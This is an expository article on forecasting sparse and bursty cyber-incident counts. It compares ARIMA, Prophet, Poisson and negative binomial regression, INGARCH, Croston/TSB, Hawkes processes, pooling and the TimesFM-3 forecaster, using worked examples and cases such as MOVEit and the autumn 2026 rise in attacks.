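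Count models have this problem too. In simulations by Homburg and colleagues, estimating the parameters from the data barely affected the median forecasts of a correctly chosen count model. It affected the upper limits much more, whether they came from a count model or one that assumed a normal distribution.

A quick check is to delete each incident in turn, refit the model and compare the forecasts. With ten incidents, this takes ten extra fits. If one deletion doubles or halves next month's forecast, the historical mean is a safer choice.

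### Daily sightings of single vulnerabilities

Several of these failures occurred together in *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, a study dated November 2025 and posted in April 2026. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, of Luxembourg's incident response centre (CIRCL), tried to forecast sightings of individual software flaws. A sighting is any public sign of activity around a flaw, such as published attack code, a detection by a scanner or a post on social media. A single flaw has no sightings on most days.

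The researchers first fitted SARIMAX, a seasonal ARIMA that also accepts other input variables, to the logarithms of the daily counts. The forecasts were nonsensical, with extremely wide intervals and some values that were negative before being converted back to counts. They then dropped the seasonal terms, used log(1+y) for each daily count y, and added a severity score that their own language model had predicted from each flaw's description.

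This helped only a little. The forecasts were more sensible and followed the peaks slightly better, but some were still negative, and the intervals often spanned many orders of magnitude. The severity score added little because it hardly changes after a flaw is published, so it can't explain why the same flaw has more sightings on some days than others.

After a sudden spike, the model tended to extrapolate downwards into negative values. Suppose, for example, that sightings fall from 12 one day to 2 the next, and the model forecasts each daily change as half the previous one. The last change was −10, so the model forecasts a change of −5, which gives a forecast of −3 for the following day. Later forecasts approach −8.

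Differencing may also explain the very wide intervals, although the researchers attribute them to short histories. If log(1+y) follows a random walk whose daily steps have a standard deviation of 0.8, its standard deviation after ten days is 0.8 × √10 ≈ 2.5. For a flaw with 2 sightings a day, the 95% interval ten days ahead runs from about −1 to 426.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had only 10 to 30 days of data for many flaws, and they estimate that ARIMA usually needs 50 to 100 observations. A forecast is most useful soon after a flaw becomes public, so waiting that long would defeat its purpose. *Forecasting very short time series* rejects fixed minimums, and for sparse data 50 to 100 observations could well be too few, because a hundred days with three sightings contain little more information than thirty days with the same three.

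Poisson regression, which models the expected count directly and can't forecast a negative count, gave steadier results, particularly with weekly totals. The researchers saw an improvement over ARIMA for the flaws with the most sightings, but they caution that the forecasts show general trends rather than precise predictions. When they refitted the Poisson model for the flaw CVE-2025-59287 using only data up to 1 November 2025, it overestimated the sightings that followed. The model also tends to miss sudden drops.

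They therefore also tried two simple curves. An exponential decay suits a flaw whose activity has passed its peak, and a logistic curve suits one whose sightings are still rising. They propose choosing between the curves by whether the recent trend slopes up or down, then forecasting ten days ahead. For CVE-2022-26134, a flaw with a long and regular record, the decay curve was inadequate, but the logistic curve handled recent bursts well.

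The study compares forecasts mainly with plots for three vulnerabilities and has no table of forecast errors. Its advice that even a rolling average will beat SARIMAX on very short series is plausible, but it gives no figures for how often or by how much. The negative forecasts and absurd intervals are convincing evidence against this use of SARIMAX, since such forecasts are unusable whatever the true count is. The evidence that Poisson regression forecasts accurately is much weaker. Sightings measure attention as well as attacks. The researchers also note that SARIMAX can do well on the total number of vulnerabilities, which is far less sparse.

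### What longer periods cost

The usual remedy for zeros is to count over longer periods, but this leaves fewer observations. Thirty days of sightings make only four weekly totals, so CIRCL's weekly counts are practical only for flaws with a longer record. Fifty weekly observations take almost a year to collect, fifty monthly ones take more than four years, and fifty quarterly ones take more than twelve, by which time the rules for recording incidents have probably changed.

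Statistical tests also become unreliable with few observations. Yim checked whether three years of total outages were stationary, using a test that starts by assuming they are not. The p-value was about 0.000002 for monthly counts and 0.10 for quarterly ones, so Yim classed the quarterly series as non-stationary. But adding up a stationary monthly series by quarter produces another stationary series, so twelve quarterly totals were probably too few for the test to detect stationarity.

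Longer periods also delay warnings. Suppose the rate jumps from 0.5 to 2 incidents a month on 1 January. A team that raises an alarm at 4 incidents in a month has a 14% chance of catching the change by the end of January and a 37% chance by the end of March. A team that counts by quarter and raises an alarm at 6 incidents has a 55% chance of catching it, but not until the end of March. Both rules give a false alarm in about 0.5% of quarters when the rate hasn't changed. Quarterly counts are therefore better for confirming a lasting increase, but only monthly counts can be used to detect it before the quarter ends.

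A three-month total updated every month has some of the advantages of both, but it needs a higher threshold because it gives more chances for a false alarm. It works for alarms but is a poor input for ARIMA. Neighbouring totals share two of their three months, which creates a correlation of 2/3 between them even if the monthly counts are independent. ARIMA would model this correlation as a real tendency for busy periods to persist.

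## What do spikes and lasting jumps do to the forecasts?

After a month with far more incidents than usual, the counts may return to normal (a spike), stay high (a level shift) or keep climbing (a steeper slope). These invented series all have 10 incidents a month up to March.

| | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing spike | 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Level shift | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
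| Change of slope | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 |

At the end of April the three series are identical, so no method can tell them apart from the counts. If the jump has a 30% chance of lasting and a 70% chance of passing, the expected count for May is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16. A forecast of 16 would be right on average, although May will probably have about 10 incidents or about 30.

Smaller jumps take longer to recognise. If the level rises from 10 to 14 and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the average since the jump takes about four months to reach two standard errors above 10.

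### One large month in an ARIMA model

In an invented series of 24 months, 23 months have 2 incidents each and one, somewhere in the middle, has 40. The correlation between neighbouring months is −0.05, so ARIMA's search would probably select the historical mean as the forecast, which is 3.6 incidents a month with a 95% interval from −11.6 to 18.8. The month with 40 incidents accounts for 96% of the variance behind that interval. The interval is far too wide for the other months, which all had 2 incidents, and it still excludes 40.

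The 3.6 is still useful for estimating a long-run average. If a month like this comes once every two years, the expected yearly total is 24 ordinary incidents plus 19 from spikes, or 43, which is about twelve times 3.6. An insurer could use that total to price a policy, but an actual year would usually have either 24 incidents or 62.

The result also depends on where the month ends. Suppose the same 38 extra incidents are split evenly across a month-end, so that two neighbouring months have 21 incidents each. The mean is unchanged, but the correlation between neighbouring months rises to 0.45, which is enough for an autoregressive term to lower the AIC. An AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.45 forecasts 11.4 incidents after a month with 21.

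If the month with 40 is the latest one, the choice of model matters far more.

| Model | Next month | A year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| AR(1) with φ = 0.4 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Exponential smoothing with α = 0.3 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Last value, ARIMA(0,1,0) | 40 | 40 |
| Last change repeated, ARIMA(0,2,0) | 78 | 496 |
| Prophet with default settings | 8.3 | 12.5 |

Exponential smoothing, a special case of ARIMA, adds 30% of the forecast error to its old forecast (2 + 0.3 × 38 = 13.4) and repeats the result for every later month. Over twelve months that makes 161 incidents, against 24 if the spike passes. Updating the forecast every month helps, but the forecast still takes seven ordinary months to return to within one incident of 2. By then the model has over-forecast by a total of nearly as many incidents as it missed in the spike.

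If 40 is the new level, the same model adjusts too slowly and its forecasts are too low. The next three are 13.4, 21.4 and 27.0, and the model takes eleven months at the new level to get within one incident of 40. The historical mean adjusts even more slowly, and still forecasts only 15.7 after another full year of 40s.

After a level shift, an autoregressive model without differencing can pull its forecasts towards a level the series has never had. Suppose a series has 10 incidents a month for a year, then 20 a month for a year. The correlation between neighbouring months is 0.88, entirely because of the jump. An AR(1) model with 0.88 as its coefficient pulls its forecasts back towards the overall mean of 15 and predicts 16 incidents for the month a year ahead. Differencing keeps the forecast at 20, but the jump then dominates the estimated size of the monthly changes. As a result, the 95%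 interval a year ahead runs from 6 to 34, even though the counts were steady before and after the jump.

### Why Prophet turns a jump into growth

Prophet's trend can change slope but can't jump, so it could approximate the jump from 10 to 20 incidents only by rising by 10 between two neighbouring changepoints and then flattening again.

Under the default settings, the penalty for the two slope changes needed to fit the jump far outweighs the improvement in fit. With a largest count of 20 and 24 months of data, the prior scale τ is 0.043 incidents a month, so the penalty would be about 460. If the counts have ordinary Poisson noise, the better fit would raise log(L) by only about 5. Prophet therefore draws a straight line through both years. On average, it forecasts 22.8 incidents for the next month and 29.7 for the month a year ahead, although the series has been level at 20 for twelve months.

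A jump near the end of the history has the opposite effect at first. Prophet's last default changepoint here is in month 19. If the count doubles to 20 in month 22, the three high months can only tilt the whole line, and the forecast for month 25 is 14.7. In Taylor and Letham's data on Facebook events, automatic ARIMA forecasts also had large trend errors when the trend had changed shortly before the forecast date.

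When the analyst knows the date of a jump, the 0-or-1 variable L_t solves the problem in both ARIMA and Prophet. Prophet's built-in trends don't include a step. Facebook's *Saving models* links to a version of the code that adds one, but the user has to install that version separately, and L_t has the same effect.

The position of a spike also affects Prophet's forecast. In the series of 2s, a 40 in the last month makes Prophet forecast a rise, while a 40 in the first month tilts the line downwards, so that the forecast a year ahead is about −5.

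In longer histories, a spike can also make the forecast intervals too wide or distort the seasonal curve. In one example from Facebook's documentation, which uses daily visits to a Wikipedia page, a long block of bad data led Prophet to fit large trend changes. The main forecast looked reasonable, but the intervals were much too wide because they allowed for equally large changes in future. In another example, extreme values in June 2015 distorted the seasonal curve, and the effect "reverberates into the future forever". With three years of monthly counts, 38 extra incidents in a single June would add about 13 incidents to the forecast for every later June.

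A spike also affects how Prophet treats ordinary months, because τ is proportional to the largest count. In the earlier example with a largest count of 6, a single month with 60 would raise τ tenfold and cut the penalty for the same slope change from 7.7 to 0.77. The spike also inflates the estimated noise, so fitting the ordinary months more closely improves the likelihood less, and the trend usually doesn't become more flexible. The smaller penalty becomes a problem when the analyst keeps the spike in the data but accounts for it separately.

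### How one software flaw becomes a thousand breaches

Large spikes in breach counts often come from one attack that reaches many organisations. In 2023, for example, a criminal group called Cl0p stole data through a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program made by Progress Software and used by thousands of governments, companies and other organisations. According to Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach*, the thefts had begun by 27 May, four days before Progress released a fix. Some victims had never used MOVEit but had hired a supplier whose contractor's subcontractor did.

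The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2023 Annual Data Breach Report* (2024) counts 102 organisations that the MOVEit attackers hit directly and 1,271 that lost data through a supplier. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) links 1,567 breach notifications to MOVEit, equivalent to 15% of the 10,626 confirmed breaches in that year's dataset. Verizon had to link them by their timing and by descriptions that it calls very vague.

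The victims also came to light slowly. Emsisoft kept a tally based on official notices, company statements and Cl0p's own website. The tally was 138 organisations in an early report, SecurityWeek's *Over 130 Organizations, Millions of Individuals Believed to Be Impacted by MOVEit*, and 597 in early August 2023, when Insurance Journal cited it. It had reached 988 by 24 August, according to SecurityWeek's *Nearly 1,000 Organizations, 60 Million Individuals Impacted by MOVEit Hack*. In June 2024 it was 2,773. TechTarget treats the tally as an estimate because a criminal group's list of victims can't be assumed to be accurate.

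The shape of the series therefore depends on the date used. If the analyst counts victims by the date of theft, MOVEit is a spike around the end of May 2023 that kept growing for a year. Using the date of notice spreads it into a hump lasting many months, which would have looked like a level shift in autumn 2023. The indirect victims were reported last. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Q3 2023 Data Breach Report* (2023) listed 79 direct and 344 indirect American victims at the end of September. By the annual report, the direct count had grown by 29% and the indirect count had nearly quadrupled.

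The centre's count of compromises rose by 1,404, from 1,801 in 2022 to a record 3,205 in 2023. MOVEit had 1,373 victims, but the similarity between that number and the rise is probably a coincidence. The centre lists 2,769 organisations affected by supply-chain attacks in 2023, more than the 2,365 compromises it attributes to cyberattacks of every kind, so its total can hardly count each affected organisation as a separate compromise. Compromises from other causes also grew, with those from system and human errors more than quadrupling from 163 to 729.

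The size of the spike also depends on how many victims file a notice. After attackers breached Blackbaud, a software supplier to charities and schools, in 2020, the company notified more than 13,000 customers, and 604 of them filed public notices that the centre tracked. The Canvas attack of April 2026 produced fifteen filings, although Stevenson notes that more than 8,000 institutions use the platform. A forecaster working from public filings would see a huge spike in 2023 and almost nothing in April 2026.

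### Should the forecaster delete the spike?

Facebook advises deleting outliers. Its first example concerned bad data, and deletion is clearly right for a typing error or a batch of undated incidents. To find outliers, Taylor and Letham suggest looking for dates on which every forecasting method made a large error. In a breach series, though, this rule would also flag the MOVEit attacks, which no model fitted to past counts could have predicted but an insurer can't leave out.

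In the series of 2s, deleting the 40 lowers the forecast from 3.6 to 2 a month and shrinks the interval to zero width. The lower forecast is better for a security team planning an ordinary month, but an insurer using it would leave out 19 of the 43 incidents expected each year.

An event indicator is a variable that is 1 in the month of the spike and 0 otherwise. Adding one lets the forecaster keep the month in the data. Packt's *Modeling outliers as special events* shows how to do this in Prophet by listing the spike as a one-off holiday, and recommends it when the cause was external and is unlikely to recur. The indicator accounts for the whole excess in that month, so in a simple regression the forecast is the same as if the month had been deleted. Unlike deletion, it also estimates the size of the event.

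In Prophet, deleting a spike of 60 brings the largest count back to 6, but giving the spike an indicator leaves the largest count at 60, so τ stays ten times as large as it would be without the spike. Because the indicator also removes the spike from the estimated noise, the trend can follow chance fluctuations more easily. Lowering the prior setting from 0.05 to 0.005 cancels the tenfold increase in τ.

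Neither remedy allows for another spike. The forecaster can add that risk by simulation, for example by giving each future month a 1-in-24 chance of 38 extra incidents. The coming year then has a 60% chance of 24 incidents and a 40% chance of at least 62, which is a more useful forecast than 43 with a symmetrical interval. But the 1-in-24 chance is a weak estimate, because one spike in two years is compatible, at the 95% level, with anything from one every four months to one every 79 years. The forecaster would need a longer record of large attacks, perhaps from other industries or countries, to narrow that range.

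Another option is to count campaigns instead of victims, so that everything the attackers did through MOVEit adds 1 to the series. If campaigns follow a Poisson distribution with λ a month, and a campaign has N victims, the monthly number of victims has

mean = λ · E[N], variance = λ · E[N²]

Suppose there are an average of 10 campaigns a month, and 99 in 100 have one victim while 1 in 100 has 200. The monthly number of campaigns has a standard deviation of 3.2. The monthly number of victims has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 63. The number of campaigns is much easier to forecast, but the forecaster still needs the distribution of N to convert campaigns into claims.

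Campaigns and victims don't even move together. These are the centre's figures for supply-chain attacks.

| Year | Attacks | Organisations affected | Organisations per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 82 | 101 | 1.2 |
| 2019 | 104 | 232 | 2.2 |
| 2020 | 69 | 694 | 10.1 |
| 2021 | 84 | 521 | 6.2 |
| 2022 | 115 | 1,745 | 15.2 |
| 2023 | 242 | 2,769 | 11.4 |

From 2019 to 2020, the number of attacks fell by a third while the number of affected organisations tripled. Both trends reversed in 2021. Grouping victims into campaigns also takes investigation, and the groups can change later. The centre lowered its total for 2021 by two and its total for 2022 by one after finding that breaches it had counted separately belonged together.

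Deleting and grouping don't help with a level shift, and the usual remedy is to fit the model only to recent months. Taylor and Letham suggest modelling different phases of a series separately when the error rises sharply from one test date to the next. An average of the last six months takes six months to fully reflect a jump, while an average of the last 24 takes two years. But the shorter average is noisier. At a steady 20 incidents a month with Poisson variation, its standard error is 1.8, twice that of the 24-month average. It also reacts more to brief spikes. One month with 40 incidents among months with 2 raises it to 8.3 for six months, after which it drops back to 2.

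Using a short window therefore assumes that the latest month's change will last, while deleting that month assumes it won't. If the forecaster has only the counts, I would not expect either method to be consistently more accurate, and it is more honest to publish a forecast for each case with its probability.

### The rise in autumn 2026

Forecasters faced this choice in October 2026. Hackmageddon's *Q3 2026 Cyber Attacks Statistics* (2026) lists 588 incidents worldwide from July to September, an average of 196 a month. September had 182, according to Hackmageddon's *Cyber Attacks Statistics September 2026* (2026), so July and August averaged 203. Hackmageddon's *Cyber Attacks Statistics October 2026* (2026) lists 438 incidents for October.

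Nothing in the third-quarter counts suggested this would happen. They drifted slightly downward, so a trend model would have forecast fewer than 200 incidents for October, and the historical mean and exponential smoothing would have forecast close to 200. With a mean of 196, a Poisson interval runs from about 169 to 223. A monthly count of 438 or more remains unlikely even after allowing for overdispersion. Its probability is well under one in a thousand with θ = 15, the value that Wheatley and colleagues found for large American breaches, and only about 1% with θ = 5.

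Information from outside the series gave a better warning, but only of the direction of the change. Stevenson reports that by the end of September the US cybersecurity agency had added 246 flaws to its list of those known to be under attack, one more than in all of 2025. That is a monthly rate about a third higher than in 2025, whereas Hackmageddon's count more than doubled in a month.

Part of the jump may come from a change in how Passeri, who compiles Hackmageddon, collects incidents. The categories grew very unevenly.

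| Motive | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 136 | 193 |
| Espionage | 35 | 27 |
| All others, including undetermined | 13 | 218 |
| Total | 184 | 438 |

September's motive counts add up to 184 rather than 182, presumably because some incidents have two motives. About 80% of the increase is in the last category, and nearly half of October's incidents have an undetermined motive. Cybercrime and espionage together grew by 29%. The technique is also unrecorded for 122 of October's 451 entries.

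The publication schedule changed at about the same time. Hackmageddon published its timeline for the first half of August on 2 September, after the period had ended. The October timeline appeared on 5 October, and Passeri describes the November one as a dashboard with daily updates. A list updated daily would include more incidents whose motive nobody has established yet, and it may also pick up small incidents that a later summary would have missed. This evidence is circumstantial, since a wave of attacks by new and unidentified groups would also leave many motives undetermined.

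The real increase could be higher or lower than 29%. Many of the undetermined incidents are probably crimes, which would make the figure too low, but wider collection could have raised the number of recorded crimes, which would make it too high. Recounting September with October's sources and rules would settle much of the uncertainty.

Official evidence supports a real rise. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the spring's daily rate, too large an increase to be ordinary variation, although a breach at one supplier can produce many reports.

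On 3 November, the chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, because AI had made it much easier to find and exploit old flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, also reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. By 24 November, the agency was describing "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The earlier warning was based on a cause, the spread of AI tools, and neither ARIMA nor Prophet can make that kind of forecast from incident counts alone.

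Analysts at the hedge fund Bridgewater went further and dated the start of the surge. In their own series of incidents, the rise coincided with the release of GLM 5.3, a powerful and cheap AI model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to MarketWatch's *Here's the precise moment when cyberattacks started increasing exponentially* (2026). The timing fits the British explanation, but it is weak evidence that this particular model caused the rise. Anyone who looks for a cause after finding a break in a series has many events to choose from, and reporting delays blur the date of the break. The headline's "exponentially" is also hard to justify so soon, because a level shift and the first weeks of exponential growth can look the same.

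Other indicators are mixed, and most end before October. Stevenson cites 7,561 organisations named on ransomware groups' websites in the first nine months of 2026, about 40% more than a year earlier. These are mostly victims that refused to pay. Breach reports to American authorities fell by 16% in the first half of the year. Neither figure rules out a jump in the autumn. The experts Stevenson interviewed thought that better detection and changing disclosure rules made the overall increase impossible to measure.

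The evidence makes a real increase very likely, but Hackmageddon's totals are a poor guide to its size and an even poorer guide to November's count. The forecast for November is 196 if October is treated as a passing spike, 269 using exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.3, 438 assuming a level shift, and 694 if the last change repeats. The actual November count can rule out some of these forecasts if Passeri collects incidents the same way in both months.

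## Which models are built for sparse counts, and do they forecast better?

ARIMA and Prophet can forecast negative counts and misjudge the chance of a month with many incidents, mainly because they assume normal errors. Some alternatives replace the normal distribution with one for counts. Others model the time between incidents or use data from other series.

### Poisson and negative binomial regression

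Poisson regression uses the date and any other inputs to predict the logarithm of the expected count:

log μ_t = a + b·t

The count in month t follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ_t, so the forecast can't be negative and the spread grows with the mean. Negative binomial regression adds an overdispersion parameter θ, which widens the intervals but usually changes the expected count very little.

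With no trend or other inputs, a Poisson model forecasts the historical mean, just as ARIMA(0,0,0) does. The two differ only in the probabilities around that mean. At a mean of 0.5 incidents a month, for example, the chance of two or more incidents is 9% under a Poisson distribution but 1.7% under a normal distribution with the same variance.

The analyst can also add the logarithm of a known quantity, such as the number of client organisations or days in the month, to the right-hand side. If only 40% of a month's incidents have been reported so far, adding log 0.4 corrects for the late reports.

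The logarithm makes long forecasts riskier because a constant b means constant percentage growth. If the expected count has risen from 1 to 2 a month over two years, the model forecasts 4 a month after another two years, while a straight line gives 3. CIRCL's Poisson forecasts for one flaw were too high.

Some series have more empty months than even a negative binomial distribution allows. A zero-inflated model adds a probability π that a month is empty whatever the rate:

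P(0) = π + (1−π)·e^(−μ)

A hurdle model uses one equation for whether any incidents happen and another for how many happen when there are any. Many zeros alone don't justify a hurdle model, since a Poisson series with a low mean also has many zeros.

### Letting the expected count depend on past counts

Ordinary Poisson regression treats months as independent once it has accounted for the trend. INGARCH, short for integer-valued generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, drops that assumption. *State-Space Representation of INGARCH Models and Their Application in Insurance* (2025) describes its use for insurance claims. In the simplest version, the expected count is

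λ_t = ω + α·y_{t−1} + β·λ_{t−1}

where y_{t−1} is last month's count and λ_{t−1} is what the model had expected for that month. The actual count then follows a Poisson or negative binomial distribution with mean λ_t.

An invented series with ω = 0.4, α = 0.3 and β = 0.5 has a long-run mean of 0.4/(1 − 0.8) = 2. If the forecast for last month was 2 incidents and there were 7, the forecast for this month is 0.4 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5, and the forecast for next month is 3.2.

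An ARIMA(1,0,1) with φ = 0.8 and θ = −0.5 gives exactly the same two forecasts, but uses one standard deviation for both. With Poisson counts, INGARCH has a standard deviation of 1.9 after the month with 7 incidents and 1.2 after an empty month. The changing mean also produces overdispersion, as Andrews (2024) notes in *Bayesian estimation for novel geometric INGARCH model*. In this example, the long-run variance is 2.5, although each month's count is Poisson given the past.

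Fixing ω at 0 and β at 1 − α turns the formula into exponential smoothing of the expected count. *fable.intermittent* (2026), a comparison of methods for series with many zeros, includes a negative binomial model of this kind. In the standard form of INGARCH, α and β can't be negative, so the model can't describe a series in which late filing of notices tends to make a busy quarter follow a quiet one.

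There is some evidence that count autoregressions forecast better than ARIMA when counts are low. *An Integer GARCH model for a Poisson process with time varying zero-inflation* (2022) cites Quddus's 2008 study of traffic accidents in Great Britain, in which a count model did better than ARIMA for relatively low counts. In that model, some of one period's events carry over into the next.

*Generalized Poisson Difference Autoregressive Processes* (2020) applied a relative of INGARCH to Hackmageddon's daily cyberattack counts for 2017 and 2018. The counts were rising, so the researchers modelled the change from one day to the next, which can be negative. They made 120 one-day-ahead forecasts with the model. Both of its weights on the past were nonzero, which shows that the daily changes were related to earlier ones, but Hackmageddon's counts depend on when reports appear as well as on when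 attacks happen.

### Croston's method and TSB

Companies that stock spare parts face a similar problem, since most parts sell nothing in most months. Croston's method, from 1972, keeps two running averages, one of the amount sold in months with sales and one of the time between those months. For incidents, the forecast is

expected count per month = average count in months with incidents / average number of months from one such month to the next

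If an organisation has a month with incidents every four months on average, and an average of two incidents in those months, Croston's method forecasts 2/4 = 0.5 incidents a month. It updates both averages only when an incident occurs, so the forecast is still 0.5 after a year without incidents.

The TSB method, named after Teunter, Syntetos and Babai, replaces the interval with the probability p that a month has any incidents, and updates it every month:

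p_t = p_{t−1} + α(o_t − p_{t−1})

Here o_t is 1 if month t had an incident and 0 if it didn't. The forecast is p_t times the average count in months with incidents. In the example, p starts at 0.25. With α = 0.2, a year without incidents lowers p to 0.017 and the forecast to 0.03 a month. That fall is probably too sharp, because an organisation whose risk hasn't changed still has a 3% chance of such a year. With α = 0.05, the forecast falls only to 0.27 a month.

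TSB therefore adjusts better than Croston's method when attacks stop, but it is more sensitive to late reports. If the last three months show no attacks only because nobody has filed the notices yet, the forecast with α = 0.2 falls by nearly half.

Both methods forecast the same number for every future month. They also give no probabilities, which is why *Intermittent time series forecasting* (2026) leaves out Croston-type methods.

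### The time between breaches

Modelling the gaps between incidents avoids choosing a counting period, so there are no empty periods to handle. If incidents follow a Poisson process with a constant rate, the gaps have an exponential distribution, whose mean equals its standard deviation. In *Dynamic Cyber Risk Estimation with Competitive Quantile Autoregression*, Dzhamtyrova and Maple (2021) studied 1,602 hacking breaches from Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. The gaps had a mean of 3.5 days and a standard deviation of 5.2 days, so they varied more than they would under such a process.

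The researchers predicted high percentiles of the next gap from the previous five gaps. They fitted the model to the first 60% of the data and tested it on the rest. If the predicted 95th percentile were right, about 31 of the test gaps would exceed it, and 26 did. Roughly the expected number of gaps also exceeded the 90th and 92nd percentiles, but the exceedances at the 92nd were not independent of each other (p = 0.015). A second version, which updated as new breaches arrived, passed all the tests.

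These results show that the stated percentiles were about right on average. The researchers didn't test a simple alternative, such as the 95th percentile of all past gaps, so it's unclear whether using previous gaps improved the forecasts. A high percentile of the gap describes an unusually long quiet spell, but security teams and insurers worry more about short gaps, which the tests didn't cover.

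Breach dates are also too coarse to measure gaps this short. When several breaches had the same date, Dzhamtyrova and Maple assigned them random times within the day. A day with four breaches therefore produces three short gaps in a row, which can look like dependence between gaps even if the organisations just filed their notices on the same day.

### When one attack makes another more likely

In a Hawkes process, each attack temporarily raises the rate of further attacks. A common version is

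λ(t) = μ + Σ β·e^(−δ(t−τ_i))

where λ(t) is the rate at time t, μ is the background rate and τ_i is the time of an earlier attack i. Each attack adds β to the rate, and this extra risk fades at speed δ. On average, an attack directly triggers n = β/δ others, which can trigger more in turn.

In an invented example with 5 background attacks a month, where each attack directly triggers an average of n = 0.5 more, the long-run average is 5/(1 − 0.5) = 10 attacks a month, and half of them are triggered by earlier attacks. Over long counting periods, the variance of the counts is 1/(1 − n)² = 4 times the mean. A negative binomial distribution can have the same variance, so overdispersed monthly counts alone are not evidence that attacks trigger each other.

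According to *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), earlier work found that Hawkes models describe the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse data more realistically than Poisson models. Poisson models are easy to improve on here, since these counts are known to be overdispersed.

Attacks can also cluster because they share a cause, such as a newly published software flaw. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) added the publication of flaws to a Hawkes model of Hackmageddon's attacks. Including flaws from the US National Vulnerability Database could halve the share of attacks attributed to earlier attacks. In the invented example, halving n to 0.25 would reduce the average chain started by one background attack from 2 attacks to 1.3. An insurer that ignored the shared cause would overestimate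 how far attacks spread from one victim to the next.

This helps to explain past attacks, but forecasting next year's attacks requires data on next year's flaws, which nobody has yet. The extra risk may also fade too quickly to affect monthly forecasts. If it halves every five days, less than 2% is left after 30 days. A Hawkes model is more useful for daily decisions during a wave of attacks, provided the data record when the attacks happened.

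### Pooling sectors or firms

All these models still have to estimate a rate from a handful of incidents. Pooling brings in data from similar series. Suppose that sectors average m incidents a month each, and that their true rates follow a gamma distribution with shape k, where a smaller k means that sectors differ more. The best estimate for one sector is then

(k + incidents in the sector) / (k/m + number of months)

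With m = 0.5, k = 2 and 24 months of data, a sector with no incidents gets an estimate of 2/28 ≈ 0.07 a month, or 0.9 a year, although its own average is zero. A sector with 30 incidents gets 1.14 a month, close to its own average of 1.25. The less informative a sector's own data are, the more its estimate relies on the other sectors. This method also avoids Prophet's forecast of zero risk for an organisation that has had 24 months without incidents.

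Pooling assumes that the sectors are comparable and have similar recording rules, but retail and healthcare, for example, have different disclosure duties. An attack like MOVEit also hits many sectors at once, so two years of data from twenty sectors contain much less information than forty independent years.

### TimesFM-3 against the classical methods

Pretrained forecasters pool far more data. They are neural networks that learn from huge collections of time series, such as web traffic and search queries, and then forecast a new series without further training. Google released one with 330 million parameters, TimesFM-3, on 31 August 2026.

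Ebrahim and El-Kotory compared it with classical methods on simulated data. They generated 200 series for each combination of nine processes and four lengths, from 24 to 200 values, making 7,200 series in total. Some processes were ARIMA models, while others had a jump in level, growth that levelled off, or mostly zeros. Each method forecast the next 12 values. The methods included automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing but not Prophet, and none of the data concerned cyberattacks.

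Automatic ARIMA did worst on seasonal ARIMA series that covered only two 12-period cycles, where its average absolute error was 2.22 times that of the best method. The software chose a non-seasonal model for all 200 of these series, and repeating the values from a year earlier worked best. Without the two-cycle series, ARIMA's worst ratio was 1.62, for growth that levelled off. TimesFM-3's worst ratio was 1.31. But on seasonal ARIMA series with at least four cycles, ARIMA's error was 21–24% lower than TimesFM-3's.

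The 2.22 probably overstates the danger for incident counts. The simulated series started from a seasonal wave with an amplitude of 10 units and random errors with a standard deviation of only 2. Few incident series have such a clear seasonal pattern, and a non-seasonal model is the right choice for those that have none.

The mostly-zero process is more relevant. It had a 30% chance of activity in each period, and active periods averaged 5 units. The table shows the error in the forecast percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, and then the error in the forecast mean. Both are scaled by the size of past changes, and lower values are better. "Plain history" uses the percentiles and mean of all past values as its forecast. iETS is a statistical model that treats whether something happens separately from how much, as Croston's method does.

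| Method | Percentiles, 24 values | Percentiles, 200 values | Mean, 24 values | Mean, 200 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain history | 0.314 | 0.286 | 0.744 | 0.703 |
| Negative binomial | 0.320 | 0.295 | 0.744 | 0.703 |
| iETS | 0.306 | 0.287 | 0.737 | 0.704 |
| TSB with past amounts | 0.330 | 0.306 | 0.764 | 0.729 |
| Croston | – | – | 0.769 | 0.709 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.325 | 0.291 | 0.760 | 0.705 |
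| Automatic ARIMA | 0.380 | 0.345 | 0.765 | 0.706 |

ARIMA's forecast mean was nearly as good as the others', particularly with 200 values, but its percentiles were about 21% worse than plain history's. Its intervals, based on a normal distribution, put probability on negative values. The count models and TimesFM-3 avoided most of this extra error, but none clearly beat plain history. For 791 of 797 series, the selected iETS model had a constant probability of activity, so its forecasts were almost the same as the historical distribution.

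TimesFM-3's usual single-number forecast, the median, had an average absolute error 22–26% lower than that of the best general-purpose classical method. This initially made TimesFM-3 look much better, but always forecasting zero had an even lower error because about 70% of the values were zero.

Two features of the simulation favoured plain history over the negative binomial. The values were independent over time, so there was no recent change for a model to detect. Most were also either zero or around 5, and a negative binomial distribution has only one peak. Monthly breach counts of 0, 1 and 2 would suit the negative binomial better.

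The percentile score also stops at the 90th, so it doesn't test the forecasts for rare, very bad months. The plain-history forecast gives zero probability to any count above the past maximum. But if monthly counts are independent and their distribution doesn't change, the month after a 24-month history has up to a 4% chance of setting a new record. A count distribution gives new records some probability, though how much depends on which distribution the analyst chooses. *Forecasting intermittent time series with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood* (Damato, Azzimonti and Corani, 2025) reports that a model based on the Tweedie distribution, which combines a spike at zero with a long upper tail, did better than a negative binomial model, especially for the highest percentiles.

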